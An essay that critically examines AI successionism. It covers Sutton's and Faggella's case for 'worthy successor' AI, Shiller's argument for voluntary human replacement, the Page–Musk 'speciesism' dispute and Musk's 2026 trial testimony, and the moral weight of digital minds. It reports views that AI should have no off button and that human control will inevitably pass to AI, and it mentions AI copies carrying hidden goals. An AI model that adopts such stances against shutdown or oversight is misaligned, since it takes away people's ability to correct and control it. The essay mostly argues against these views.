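Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied to the essay in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can still achieve differential development, or speeding up some technologies relative to others. The order matters even if every invention arrives eventually. For example, a vaccine is worth much more before an epidemic than after it.

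Even if humanity's loss of control to AI is inevitable, its timing matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that humanity permanently loses control. The average wait is then 100 years. If careful policy cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the average wait becomes 1,000 years. The loss is still practically certain over a long enough period, but the policy delays it by 900 years on average. At ten billion births a century, that means 90 billion more people are born into a world that humans still run.

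Barnett and colleagues reply that delay also has victims, because people alive today will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. That is a serious harm, but arguing about it makes sense only if we can choose the pace. They agree that we can, since they say the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

### From inevitable to good

Sutton told Patel that the possibilities include good and bad outcomes, but he encourages people to think positively. His main reason is a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Until now, he says, minds have come about by replication, and parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. With designed minds, we would understand what we were making and could improve it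 deliberately. He considers this a major transition for the universe and thinks we should be proud of it.

The universe has no point of view, so Sutton is imagining one and giving it a scientist's interest in new things. A star is more interesting than a cloud of dust, but no one was wronged while there was only dust. Sutton also overstates the contrast between replication and design. Engineers train today's AI systems on huge amounts of data and then run experiments to find out what they have made, which is closer to raising a child than to designing a bridge. Patel objected that people may soon give great power to entities they don't fully understand.

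Taking pride in succession is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is inevitable. People can be proud of a cathedral because they could have chosen not to build it. If our choices contributed enough to succession for us to deserve credit, we also deserve blame if it goes badly.

Sutton says it is up to us whether to see AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. But how people feel about the systems won't change what the systems do. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that no one would happily hand power to a coming generation of Nazis because they were family. He added that a Russian fed up with the tsar in 1900 would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

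The title of Moravec's *Mind Children* assumes that AIs would be humanity's offspring. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects that comparison. Apes evolved into humans through an unbroken line of parents and children. The paper compares AI succession instead to a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be an improvement, but they would not be the chimpanzees' descendants. The paper accepts that if human extinction were nearly certain anyway, it would be worth trying to leave behind a good AI, which would then take nothing from anybody.

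Sutton's last reason is that we shouldn't overrate what we would be giving up. Most people have no influence over who controls the atom bomb, and he considers humanity's record pretty bad. Faggella's podcast episode with him, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". This is partly true, but a citizen who can't stop a war can often still vote, move house, join a union or have a child. All of these depend on institutions that answer to humans at least occasionally, so having little control is a poor reason to give up what remains.

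### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts that podcast and organised the New York symposium on the subject, argues that AI could deserve to replace us. The two traits he most wants in a worthy successor are consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists coined the second term for a living thing's ability to keep producing itself, and Faggella extends it to include the ability to keep developing in new directions.

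Faggella wants to see *potentia* grow. The word is Latin for "power", and the philosopher Baruch Spinoza used it for a thing's ability to act and to persist. Faggella uses it to mean roughly the whole range of powers that life could have. A bacterium can sense sugar and swim towards it. Humans have language, surgery and spacecraft. A successor might have abilities that we can't imagine, just as a bacterium can't imagine a symphony. He thinks our happiness, love and sense of meaning are slight compared with what is possible.

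He therefore dismisses the hope that humans will always be in charge as a fantasy of an "eternal hominid kingdom". He thinks it is unrealistic, for reasons like Sutton's, and also a poor ambition. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a tweet in which he says that "dumb apes forever" would be a terrible ending for life on Earth. The word "eternal" makes his opponents' position sound sillier than it is, because someone can oppose handing over the world to AI this century without having any opinion about the distant future.

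He doesn't think every successor would be acceptable. His show notes refer to preferable and non-preferable futures, and his interview with the writer Robert Wright (2026) partly covered succession scenarios to avoid. He can consistently oppose the torment or destruction of people, since an AI could have every quality he admires without harming anyone. But to rule out harm, he also needs a principle about how a successor may come to power, because admiring those qualities isn't enough.

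Kulveit quotes another tweet in which Faggella describes a being "above man as man is above rodents". In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether there could be a being whose life deserves priority over ours, as a human life does over a frog's. A being might qualify by having much more of something that already matters morally. If pleasure and pain are what matter, a machine that could feel vastly more pleasure than a person might have a stronger claim.

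Even then, priority in an emergency does not confer a right to take over. Most of us would save a child from a fire before a frog, but it doesn't follow that we may drain every pond where frogs live. People do drain ponds, however, usually without considering whether it is permissible, so the comparison with rodents offers little reassurance to anyone in the rodents' position.

"Deserve" is also an odd word here. A tennis champion deserves the trophy because the players entered a competition and accepted its rules, but humanity never entered a competition in which the planet goes to the most capable.

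### Can one quantity measure what matters?

Critics also make a more technical objection, that maximizing any single quantity leads to absurd results. Many successionists admire complexity, for example, since brains and cities are complex. One precise measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A novel has more, and random noise has the most, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. Coin tosses almost always produce a string close to the maximum, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits. If value were complexity, a record of coin tosses would therefore be worth more than a book of the same length.

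Maximizing entropy is no better, since a thin, uniform cloud of gas has the most entropy. Some people then switch to negentropy, which is roughly how far matter is from that state, but maximizing it gives a frozen universe in which nothing moves. "Intelligence" seems to escape the problem, but perhaps only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to work out what its maximum would look like. The same may be true of potentia.

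Faggella's defenders reply that potentia describes an open-ended process, not a quantity, in which life keeps becoming richer and more varied with no final state to aim at. They compare it to research on open-endedness, which studies systems that keep producing new things indefinitely. They say he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, which is a wider question than whether humans or machines should be in charge.

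This answers the objection about maxima, because a process without a target can't overshoot it, but it doesn't explain which processes are good. Evolution is open-ended, and it produced both songbirds and wasps that lay their eggs inside living caterpillars. One defender adds that the process should respect the individuality of human beings. This is welcome, but it comes from ordinary morality, and a successor that respected human individuality would look quite like what many opponents of successionism want.

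### The forest successionist

In one critic's parable, you are walking in a forest when a "forest successionist" tells you that he can build a much better one. You say that you like the smell, the insects and the way the leaves rustle. He promises plastic plants with all of those properties, only more so, and calls you backward when you still prefer the real forest. The critic worries that any list of what people value is incomplete, so if someone builds exactly what is on the list and clears away the rest, we may lose things we didn't know we cared about.

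Readers soon noticed that the parable assumes its answer, because plastic trees are obviously worse than living ones. One reader pointed out that loggers have already cut down 96 per cent of the old redwoods on America's west coast, and that a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, so the forest you are defending may be a poor remnant. He imagined a better forest that many people would love to visit, with living trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, walkways high in the branches, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone.

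But he also said he wouldn't replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety is valuable. He would want to build it somewhere and see how it turned out. That is a sensible way to treat an uncertain improvement, and human extinction would rule it out. Even if the replacement is better in every way, people, unlike trees, usually object to being replaced.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

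Even if AI successors would have better lives, proponents of replacement still have to show who may replace whom, and how. The philosopher Derek Shiller addresses this more carefully than most of them in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argues that once we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He says this should happen without force, without requiring anyone to commit suicide, and without taking away anyone's freedom to have children. Humans would have fewer children in each generation, or none.

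He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, write novels and be happy. He says that evolution shaped us to survive rather than to live well, and he assumes that we can leave our worst features out of these minds, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that we can never satisfy.

Shiller bases his moral premise on a puzzle about future people. Suppose we use up a resource and life is much worse in 200 years. Our policy also affects who meets whom, so the people alive then would not otherwise have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most of us think it was wrong. Shiller concludes that it was wrong because we chose a future with less wellbeing over one with more, not because we harmed particular individuals. If that is wrong when we benefit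 from it, he argues, we should also choose more wellbeing when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Creating happier beings in place of human descendants would be one way to do this.

This argument is clever, and its structure is fairly hard to fault. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, says that the promise of a better state than present humanity is the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman, and then questions it. One can also doubt that failing to create a better future is as bad as spoiling one. Shiller replies that this distinction requires a normal course of events for comparison, and that there may not be one when everything depends on our choice. But for most people there is an obvious normal course, in which people who want children have them.

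He considers the objection that human life needs its imperfections, since overcoming difficulties is part of a good life. He answers that designers could give artificial beings difficulties too, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if we had exactly the right amount of misery. Another objection is that we could improve ourselves instead. He thinks it will be easier to build new beings than to repair bodies that were never meant for repair, and that even improved humans would still need farmland.

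The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than we are, but he allows that we might keep a small number of humans for diversity's sake. If a few human communities can survive, the argument supports having many artificial beings and fewer humans rather than human extinction.

In a footnote, Shiller says it is about equally plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth to stop suffering in the wild. Some readers will admire the consistency, while others will take it as a sign of an earlier mistake in the argument. Shiller acknowledges that sceptics may read the whole paper as a reductio, an argument that casts doubt on its premises by showing where they lead, and he asks them to say which premise they reject.

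### What would it cost the people alive now?

His principle applies only if our sacrifice is comparatively small, and that depends on the size of the gain it is compared with. Suppose a policy took a full year of happy life from each of the eight billion people alive today and gave one extra happy hour to each of the 100 trillion future beings in the longtermist sum. We would lose eight billion years and they would gain more than eleven billion. Measured this way, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is comparatively small.

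Concern for future wellbeing would, by itself, justify overriding the last parents who were reluctant to go along. Shiller doesn't want that result. He says that extinction would have to be possible in relative comfort, and he excludes force entirely. But these limits come from respect for people alive now rather than concern for future wellbeing.

The loss may also be greater than he thinks, even if nobody pushes. Many people find their lives meaningful partly because others will carry on after them. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, calls this the collective afterlife and argues that artificial beings with human-like lives could provide it. That would comfort some people and not others. A woman who spends her life writing songs in Welsh might be glad that robots will sing them, or she might feel that the point was for her neighbours' grandchildren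 to sing them. In any case, Danaher argues for creating artificial offspring, which people can do and still have grandchildren.

### Can succession be voluntary?

Sutton told Patel that it is very important for change to be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. If it is inevitable, people can't refuse it, so their agreement doesn't count for much.

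Sutton may mean that individuals should be free to stay out of the succession. A farmer can keep using horses after everyone else buys a tractor, and no one has wronged him. But that freedom protects the farmer only as long as he keeps his land, and Sutton expects resources and power to flow to the most intelligent. The people who stayed out would depend on the goodwill of those who left them behind.

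Shiller's gentler version depends on voluntary childlessness, which not everyone will choose. Suppose 99 per cent of people decide to have no children. That leaves 80 million who want them. If each couple among them has three, and their descendants do the same, their numbers grow by half each generation and pass eight billion after about twelve generations, or some 350 years. Unless someone interferes, humans and artificial beings go on living alongside each other, which is a perfectly good outcome but isn't replacement.

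Some supporters of a handover accept something like this from the start. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for a future that AI systems steer towards what is truly good, even if the result seems alien to us. It suggests a deal in which present human values govern the region of space around us, and AI systems use the distant parts to create as much value as possible. People would lose much less under this deal than through extinction, and most of the universe is empty as far as we know. But the deal would be hard to enforce, because once the AI systems are far stronger than people, the human region would last only as long as they honoured the agreement.

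Kulveit says that people alive today have no right to make an extinction-level decision for all potential future humans, and that doing so would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors would also condemn us for dropping religions and kingdoms that they struggled to preserve, which we have done with a clear conscience. The appeal to potential people could also support creating artificial beings, because those we never create are potential people too. A simpler and more convincing objection is that eight billion people already have lives, plans and children, and have never authorised anyone to trade these for something better.

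### Leaving the choice to a wiser humanity

Kulveit would instead let a later humanity decide whether to hand over to AI. He thinks individual people could be much wiser and cleverer than they are, that humanity as a whole is even further from its potential, and that we should improve both first.

If the future is long, delay loses little of its value. Suppose a utopia would last a million years and be equally valuable each year. Starting it a century late would lose one ten-thousandth of that value. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if an extra century of thought raises the chance of choosing well by more than about 0.01 percentage points, which it ought to do. Shiller says the case for replacement is stronger because its benefits would accrue for generations, but that also strengthens the case for waiting.

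This calculation leaves some things out. Another disaster might strike during the wait, and a rival might not wait. The people whom Barnett and colleagues worry about would still be dying of curable diseases, though curing them doesn't require handing the world to AI. It is also unclear what would count as a wiser humanity. Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, an interview with the philosopher in a series on worthy successors, describes the successor in its title as a wiser civilisation that uses AI. If people become wise by relying on AI at every step, they may have already given up much of their control before they decide whether to hand over the rest.

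One argument against waiting to accept AI succession depends on already knowing what we would learn by waiting. On this argument, if you expect that after fifty years of living with kind and thoughtful AI systems you will prefer them to your own great-grandchildren as heirs, and you expect to be right, you should adopt that view today. But someone who knew that reflection would end that way would have little left to reflect on. We don't know yet, and we might find out that the AI systems were only good at seeming kind.

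The astronomer Martin Rees, another of Faggella's guests, is willing to step aside on the condition given in the title of his episode, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (Faggella's *Martin Rees*). That at least gives later generations something definite to investigate. But it would be odd to apply the condition only to machines. Humans are conscious too, so people who think consciousness is reason enough to give machines the future have to explain why it isn't reason enough to let humans keep a share of it.

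### Defending one's own kind

Some opponents of successionism think it is a mistake to debate these arguments at all. In their view, people are entitled to protect themselves and their family lines without having to prove that they are the best possible use of their atoms. This view has a lot to recommend it, because a homeowner may stop a burglar without showing that he would make better use of his belongings than the burglar would.

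The reply is that anyone can claim a bare right to favour their own kind. AI systems could invoke it when taking the galaxy for themselves. An AI company's founders could say they are defending their own project and need not justify it. If every group may pursue what it wants, the strongest will get its way, and in the long run that probably won't be us.

A rule that protects people can avoid this if it binds everyone equally. The man with the burglar has a right to keep his own toaster, but not to take his neighbour's. Humans can claim a right not to be killed, robbed or tricked out of their future, and can grant the same right to any AI that can be wronged. Caring about one's own continuation isn't unique to humans either. Sutton expects AI systems to send out copies of themselves to learn things, and then to worry about reabsorbing them, because a returning copy could carry hidden goals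 and take over the original's mind. An AI with that worry should easily understand why humans object to being replaced.

Yet a rule against force and fraud won't prevent every unwanted succession. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella expects most people to have some kind of AI agent that they can interact with all the time. Suppose these agents are honest, obey the law and give better advice than people do, so we follow it. Companies run by AI make better offers than companies run by people, so owners sell. Each sale is voluntary, but after a century humans own and decide very little. To prevent this, people would have to ban the sale of some things, as they already do with votes. Selling a vote is illegal even when the buyer and seller both agree to it, because once enough people have sold their votes, everyone else's are worth nothing.

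## The speciesism charge and the dispute between Larry Page and Elon Musk

Critics often accuse people who defend humanity's place in the future of speciesism, meaning that they favour humans merely for being human. The charge became famous after Larry Page called his friend Elon Musk a speciesist during an argument at a party about whether machines might replace people. Page had co-founded Google and was running it at the time. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

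### What witnesses and biographers report

The earliest detailed account comes from another guest, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded an AI safety non-profit. His book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a party that Musk and his then wife gave in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page and Musk argued into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page said that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page sometimes accused Musk of speciesism for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were based on silicon.

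Other accounts date the conversation differently. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay, puts it in 2017, but that is only the year Tegmark's book came out. The biographer Walter Isaacson puts it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, in an extract in Readly's *The control key* (2023). In his version, Musk warned that AI might make our species irrelevant or extinct, and Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light. Page thought this sentimental, and asked why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable. TIME gives Musk's reply as "Well, yes, I am pro-human," followed by a ruder statement that he liked humanity.

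The date affects what the quarrel can explain. If it happened in 2013, it came before Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, a purchase that Musk tried to stop. If it happened in 2015, it came a few months before the founding of OpenAI, which fits the story Musk now tells. The two men may have argued more than once, since Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions* reports that Musk recalled several arguments with Page, but they probably first had this exchange on only one of the two dates. Tegmark was there, and his book came out six years before Isaacson's, so 2015 is the better guess. The New York Times also chose 2015 in its 2023 account of the party. In that account, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won.

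### Musk's testimony

Musk described the conversation under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, whom he accused of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he placed the conversation in 2015 and said Page had predicted an AI utopia. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk called that insane, and Page called him a speciesist. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult, since he then set out to create the opposite of Google.

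Tegmark's book supports Musk's account of the insult and of Page's enthusiasm for digital life, but not of the remark that human extinction would be fine, for which Musk seems to be the only source. Tegmark describes an optimist who expects things to go well, while Musk describes someone who doesn't mind if they go as badly as possible for us. There is also a little evidence against Musk's description. Fortune (2023) reports that in 2014 Page called Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity" a worthy goal. It would be odd for someone who didn't care whether humanity survived to admire that goal, though Page could have admired it and still preferred something he thought better.

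Musk had a reason to tell the story well, because it helped to show that OpenAI began as a public safeguard against Google. But he did not invent it for the trial. LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to create a 'digital god'* (2023) reports that in April 2023, the year before he sued, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that there had been witnesses, and happily admitted to being "fully a speciesist". The story may still have become sharper with retelling, and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, doubted Musk's memory of other events. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

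Page does not appear to have given his own account in public, but he rarely gives interviews, so his silence confirms nothing. Small (November 2026) wrote in *Larry Page Reportedly Gave This Two-Word Prediction About the Future of AI* that the two men still don't talk. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. If that is right, the friendship survived their argument about human extinction and ended over Sutskever's hiring.

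The trial settled none of this. Fortune (2026) reports that on 18 May the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation because he had sued after the three-year time limit. DW adds that the verdict was advisory, that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and their task did not include deciding what Page said at a party.

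### The biological bootloader

In court Musk spoke as humanity's defender, but elsewhere he has described humans as a stage on the way to digital superintelligence. Beckman's *Techno-Oligarchen wollen die Menschheit durch ein Maschinen-Zeitalter ersetzen* quotes him as writing that humanity increasingly looks like a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and is not needed afterwards. In 2024 Musk also predicted that biological intelligence would end up as less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, though he thought it could still serve as a backstop because silicon chips work badly in some conditions.

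Musk's statement "It looks as though we are a bootloader" is a forecast that someone who dreads the outcome could also make. It doesn't establish Beckman's reading that, for Musk, humanity's goal is to produce its own replacement.

Other remarks are harder to reconcile with the testimony. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports Musk as saying that nobody should press a stop button for AI even if one existed, and that humans may lose control of the technology completely within ten years. He compared the future relationship between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees. He didn't expect robots to conquer the world, but he did expect decisions to pass out of human hands, a form of control succession that he would allow. He put the risk of extinction above zero and thought that extraordinary abundance was the most likely result.

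Musk's position is consistent if what he refuses to accept is human extinction, and he thinks well-raised machines will keep us alive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he compared AI in court to a very smart child whom you can't control once it grows up, but in whom you can instil honesty and goodness. In December 2026, Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reported that he wanted to imbue AI with American values such as freedom of thought. Richard Sutton also compares AI to a child. In the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot quotes, he asks whether you would want a button that turns your child off for doing the wrong thing. So Musk and Sutton both expect AI to escape our control, and both oppose an off button. But Musk would consider it a disaster if AI killed humanity, whereas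 Sutton can imagine circumstances in which that would be acceptable.

Musk's AI company, xAI, seems to have dismissed an employee over this difference in 2025. According to Tech Issues Today, Michael Druggan announced that he had lost his job because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". He belonged to the "worthy successor" movement. When another user wrote, "I would prefer my child to live," Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest). He later said that he was not anti-human and did not want extinction, but that superintelligence was worth the risk. The evidence for why he was dismissed is mainly his own statement. PUPUWEB reports that Musk commented, "Philosophical disagreements", but xAI does not appear to have explained the decision.

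In a longer post that Tech Issues Today quotes, Druggan imagined a future AI that mattered morally 10^100 times as much as a person. He thought it would be very selfish of him to stop anyone from creating it, even if it endangered him and his loved ones. A number that large outweighs almost everything else in the argument. Suppose the chance of creating this AI were one in 10^80, roughly the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. The expected gain would still equal the moral significance of 10^20 people, more than ten billion times the number alive. Anyone who reasons this way must risk everybody's life whenever someone describes a being with enough moral significance.

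Druggan's argument also differed from Page's. He claimed that an AI might matter far more than we do, while the word "speciesism" comes from an argument about equality.

### What speciesism means

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against animal experiments that he handed out in Oxford. He meant it to recall "racism", because he thought both prejudices give moral importance to physical differences that have none. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he defined it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species.

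Singer's alternative is the equal consideration of interests, which means giving the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. In his example, a slap that would hurt a baby badly may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. But a harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and Singer thinks that blow would be just as wrong. The principle doesn't require equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting. Nor does it make every death equally bad. Singer holds that killing a being who has plans for the future is usually worse than killing one who can't have any, whatever their species.

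AI systems don't belong to a species, so the word "speciesism" fits them loosely. The corresponding prejudice would be to discount a being's interests because its mind runs on silicon. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues against this in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future AI systems are quite likely to be moral patients, and that we shouldn't discriminate against them for running on silicon or for having emerged from machine learning instead of natural selection. In his view, anyone who wants to treat them as property or deny them the freedom to pursue their own goals should give a specific ethical reason.

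This demand is fair and sometimes easy to meet. Few people would call it discrimination to stop a man whose goal is to burn down your house. Under Barnett's principle, we should apply the same test to a machine, and a dangerous machine would fail it for the same reason.

### From equal weight to replacement

The speciesism charge contains two claims that people rarely separate. The first is that an AI's interests count as much as equal human interests, and the second is that it is therefore fine if AI replaces humans. I think the second doesn't follow from the first, because equal weight protects each group from the other. If equal weight justified AI systems eliminating humans, it would also justify humans deleting every conscious AI to make room for more children, which nobody who uses "speciesist" as a criticism would accept.

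The argument from equal weight to replacement needs another premise. One candidate, which Derek Shiller defends, is that the successors' lives would be much better than ours. Another is that individuals are interchangeable, so nothing is lost when an equally happy being takes a dead one's place. Singer, who did most to spread the speciesism charge, examined this idea in *Practical Ethics*, asking whether a farmer who painlessly kills a happy hen and raises another has made the world any worse. He resisted extending the idea to people and other beings who are aware of themselves and want to go on living, because killing them defeats those wishes and creating someone new doesn't fulfil them.

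In the Wall Street Journal essay, Sutton said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, it would be OK for AI to wipe us out. The second claim does not follow from the first. Most secular opponents of succession could agree that human DNA is not sacred and still object to AI killing people.

Page may have been relying on a factual premise instead. According to Tegmark, he thought that letting digital minds be free would almost certainly turn out well, and Musk was asking him how he knew. Calling Musk a speciesist did not answer that question. However much digital minds matter, they might destroy everything else that matters, and a person with no bias towards humans would want to know how likely that is.

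Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tests the speciesism charge in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) by imagining that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to defend itself if it could. He then asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out, and says this would be a very strange use of the word.

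Some of his readers disagreed. One Astral Codex Ten commenter argued that our sympathy for people who fight back depends on deterrence, since a country that resists one invader discourages the next. When the threat comes only once, he thought, resistance is worthwhile only if it prevents more suffering than it causes. He gave the example of a million people facing extermination who have a weapon that will certainly kill ten million and give them a 10 per cent chance of survival. He thought they shouldn't use the weapon, which would save 100,000 lives on average and kill a hundred times as many.

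That may be right about the weapon, but it makes little difference to the case of AI. The alien fleet is already on its way when we discover it, so the only way to stop it is to kill the crew. Nobody has yet built the AI systems that would replace us, and a company can decide not to build them without killing anyone.

### Pain, consciousness and numbers

The part of the charge about equal weight is much stronger. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers test her in virtual situations and trick her into believing that she has escaped. When they dislike her choices, they erase her memory and adjust her. Suppose something in this process hurts Emma as much as a burn hurts a nurse, and you can relieve only one of them. If you choose the nurse just because she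 has a biological body, you are doing what Ryder and Singer condemned.

Yet Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems like Emma, and that we should delay them until we have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that such systems should replace humanity, and they add that their conclusion is no argument for creating wholly unaligned ones. Taking the interests of AI systems seriously can therefore be a reason to build fewer of them.

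If an AI has no experiences, the charge fails, because the AI has no pain to weigh against ours and preferring a person to it is no more a prejudice than preferring a person to a lawnmower. Page seems to have overlooked this on the night of the party. Tegmark recalls that Page called the question of machine consciousness a red herring over dinner. Tegmark takes a similar view of the danger from AI in the same book, pointing out that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. Both are right that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness. But caring more about the pedestrian can't wrong the car unless the car has some interest of its own at stake.

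A few philosophers think that having goals could be enough for moral standing, even without feelings. Their view requires a stricter definition of goals than Tegmark's, which counts a heat-seeking missile as having the goal of hitting its target. Evading the missile does not wrong it.

As of 2026, nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious. Scientists have several competing theories of consciousness and no generally accepted test for it in machines. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate among existing systems, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. A chatbot's reports of its own feelings are poor evidence, because it learned from the writing of people who have feelings. Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if it has a non-negligible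 probability of being conscious. That probability is a sensible reason to avoid cruelty to a machine, but handing the world over to AI on that basis would be reckless.

The speciesism charge is hardest to answer when digital minds outnumber people. Suppose a flood threatens a town of 1,000 people and a data centre running 10,000 conscious digital minds, and rescuers can save only one of the two sites. If the digital minds' lives are as good as the people's, and both would live another forty years if saved, the town would lose 40,000 years of life and the data centre 400,000. Giving each year equal weight therefore favours saving the data centre.

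The answer changes if the minds have backups from the day before. Together they would then lose 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so the rescuers should save the town, and doing so would not be prejudiced. The answer may also change if the 10,000 minds are identical copies thinking identical thoughts, since it is unclear whether they are 10,000 lives or one life in 10,000 places. A single digital mind that doubled its number 33 times would become about 8.6 billion minds, more than the number of human beings. If numbers alone settled such choices, the owner of a large enough data centre could make sure that humans always lost.

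None of this justifies saving the town in the original case, where the minds are distinct and have no backups. Someone who wants to save it has to say it is permissible to care more about one's own kind.

### Which side are you on?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended roughly this view in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant, and that saying humans matter means that they matter to us. Sigal Samuel makes a similar point against successionists in Vox, writing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". AI systems with feelings would presumably be valuable to themselves too, so this reply gives us a reason to look after our own survival but doesn't show that theirs is worthless.

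Williams also thought the comparison with racism fails. When racists have to justify themselves, they seldom say only "because he's white". They make claims about intelligence or character that are false or wouldn't justify the treatment even if true. By contrast, people openly give "because she's a human being" as a reason, for example for pulling a stranger out of a river.

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. If some human philosophers agreed with the aliens, Williams thought, the only thing left to ask those philosophers would be "Which side are you on?"

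But people have also asked this question in ethnic wars, usually to silence anyone who objected to the killing. Singer criticised Williams along these lines. A racist could say that his own people matter to him and that there is no cosmic standpoint from which to judge this. Williams's remark about bad justifications doesn't answer this racist, who offers no justification and simply prefers his own people.

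A more convincing defence distinguishes between what we may do for our own side and what we may do to others. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's education, but she may not harm the other applicants. Racists do much of their harm by denying other people things they are owed, such as safety, wages and votes. By this standard, loyalty to humans could justify raising human children and leaving them the Earth instead of filling it with happier machines, but it couldn't justify ignoring Emma's pain.

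The flood is harder to judge. We would probably forgive a rescuer who saved his own child before two strangers, but not one who let a full ferry sink to save a stranger from his own country. Shared humanity is a weaker tie than parenthood but a stronger one than shared nationality. Saving one human instead of ten digital minds may be near the point where reasonable people disagree, and saving one instead of a million would be much harder to defend. We don't need to appeal to loyalty to condemn the outcome Musk said he feared, in which AI wipes out all humans, because the killing would be wrong even if humans and digital minds had equal moral weight.

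### Alexander's conditions

Alexander is willing to welcome AI heirs under some conditions. He writes that he first saw an unbridgeable gap in values between Page and Musk, then realised he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the optimistic story, AI systems live peacefully alongside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they argue about philosophy, build monuments and remember us fondly. In the pessimistic one, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips because that was its goal.

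He would want the successors to be conscious, since a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He would also prefer them to be clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at the same time, but he isn't sure whether they would form something more like a nation or a hive mind. He also hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would survive under almost any goal, because even an AI built to make paperclips needs physics. Music might not, since it may be an accidental by-product of how human brains developed, and a system ruthlessly trained for one purpose could lose it. He says that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI systems that did not want to replace us by force.

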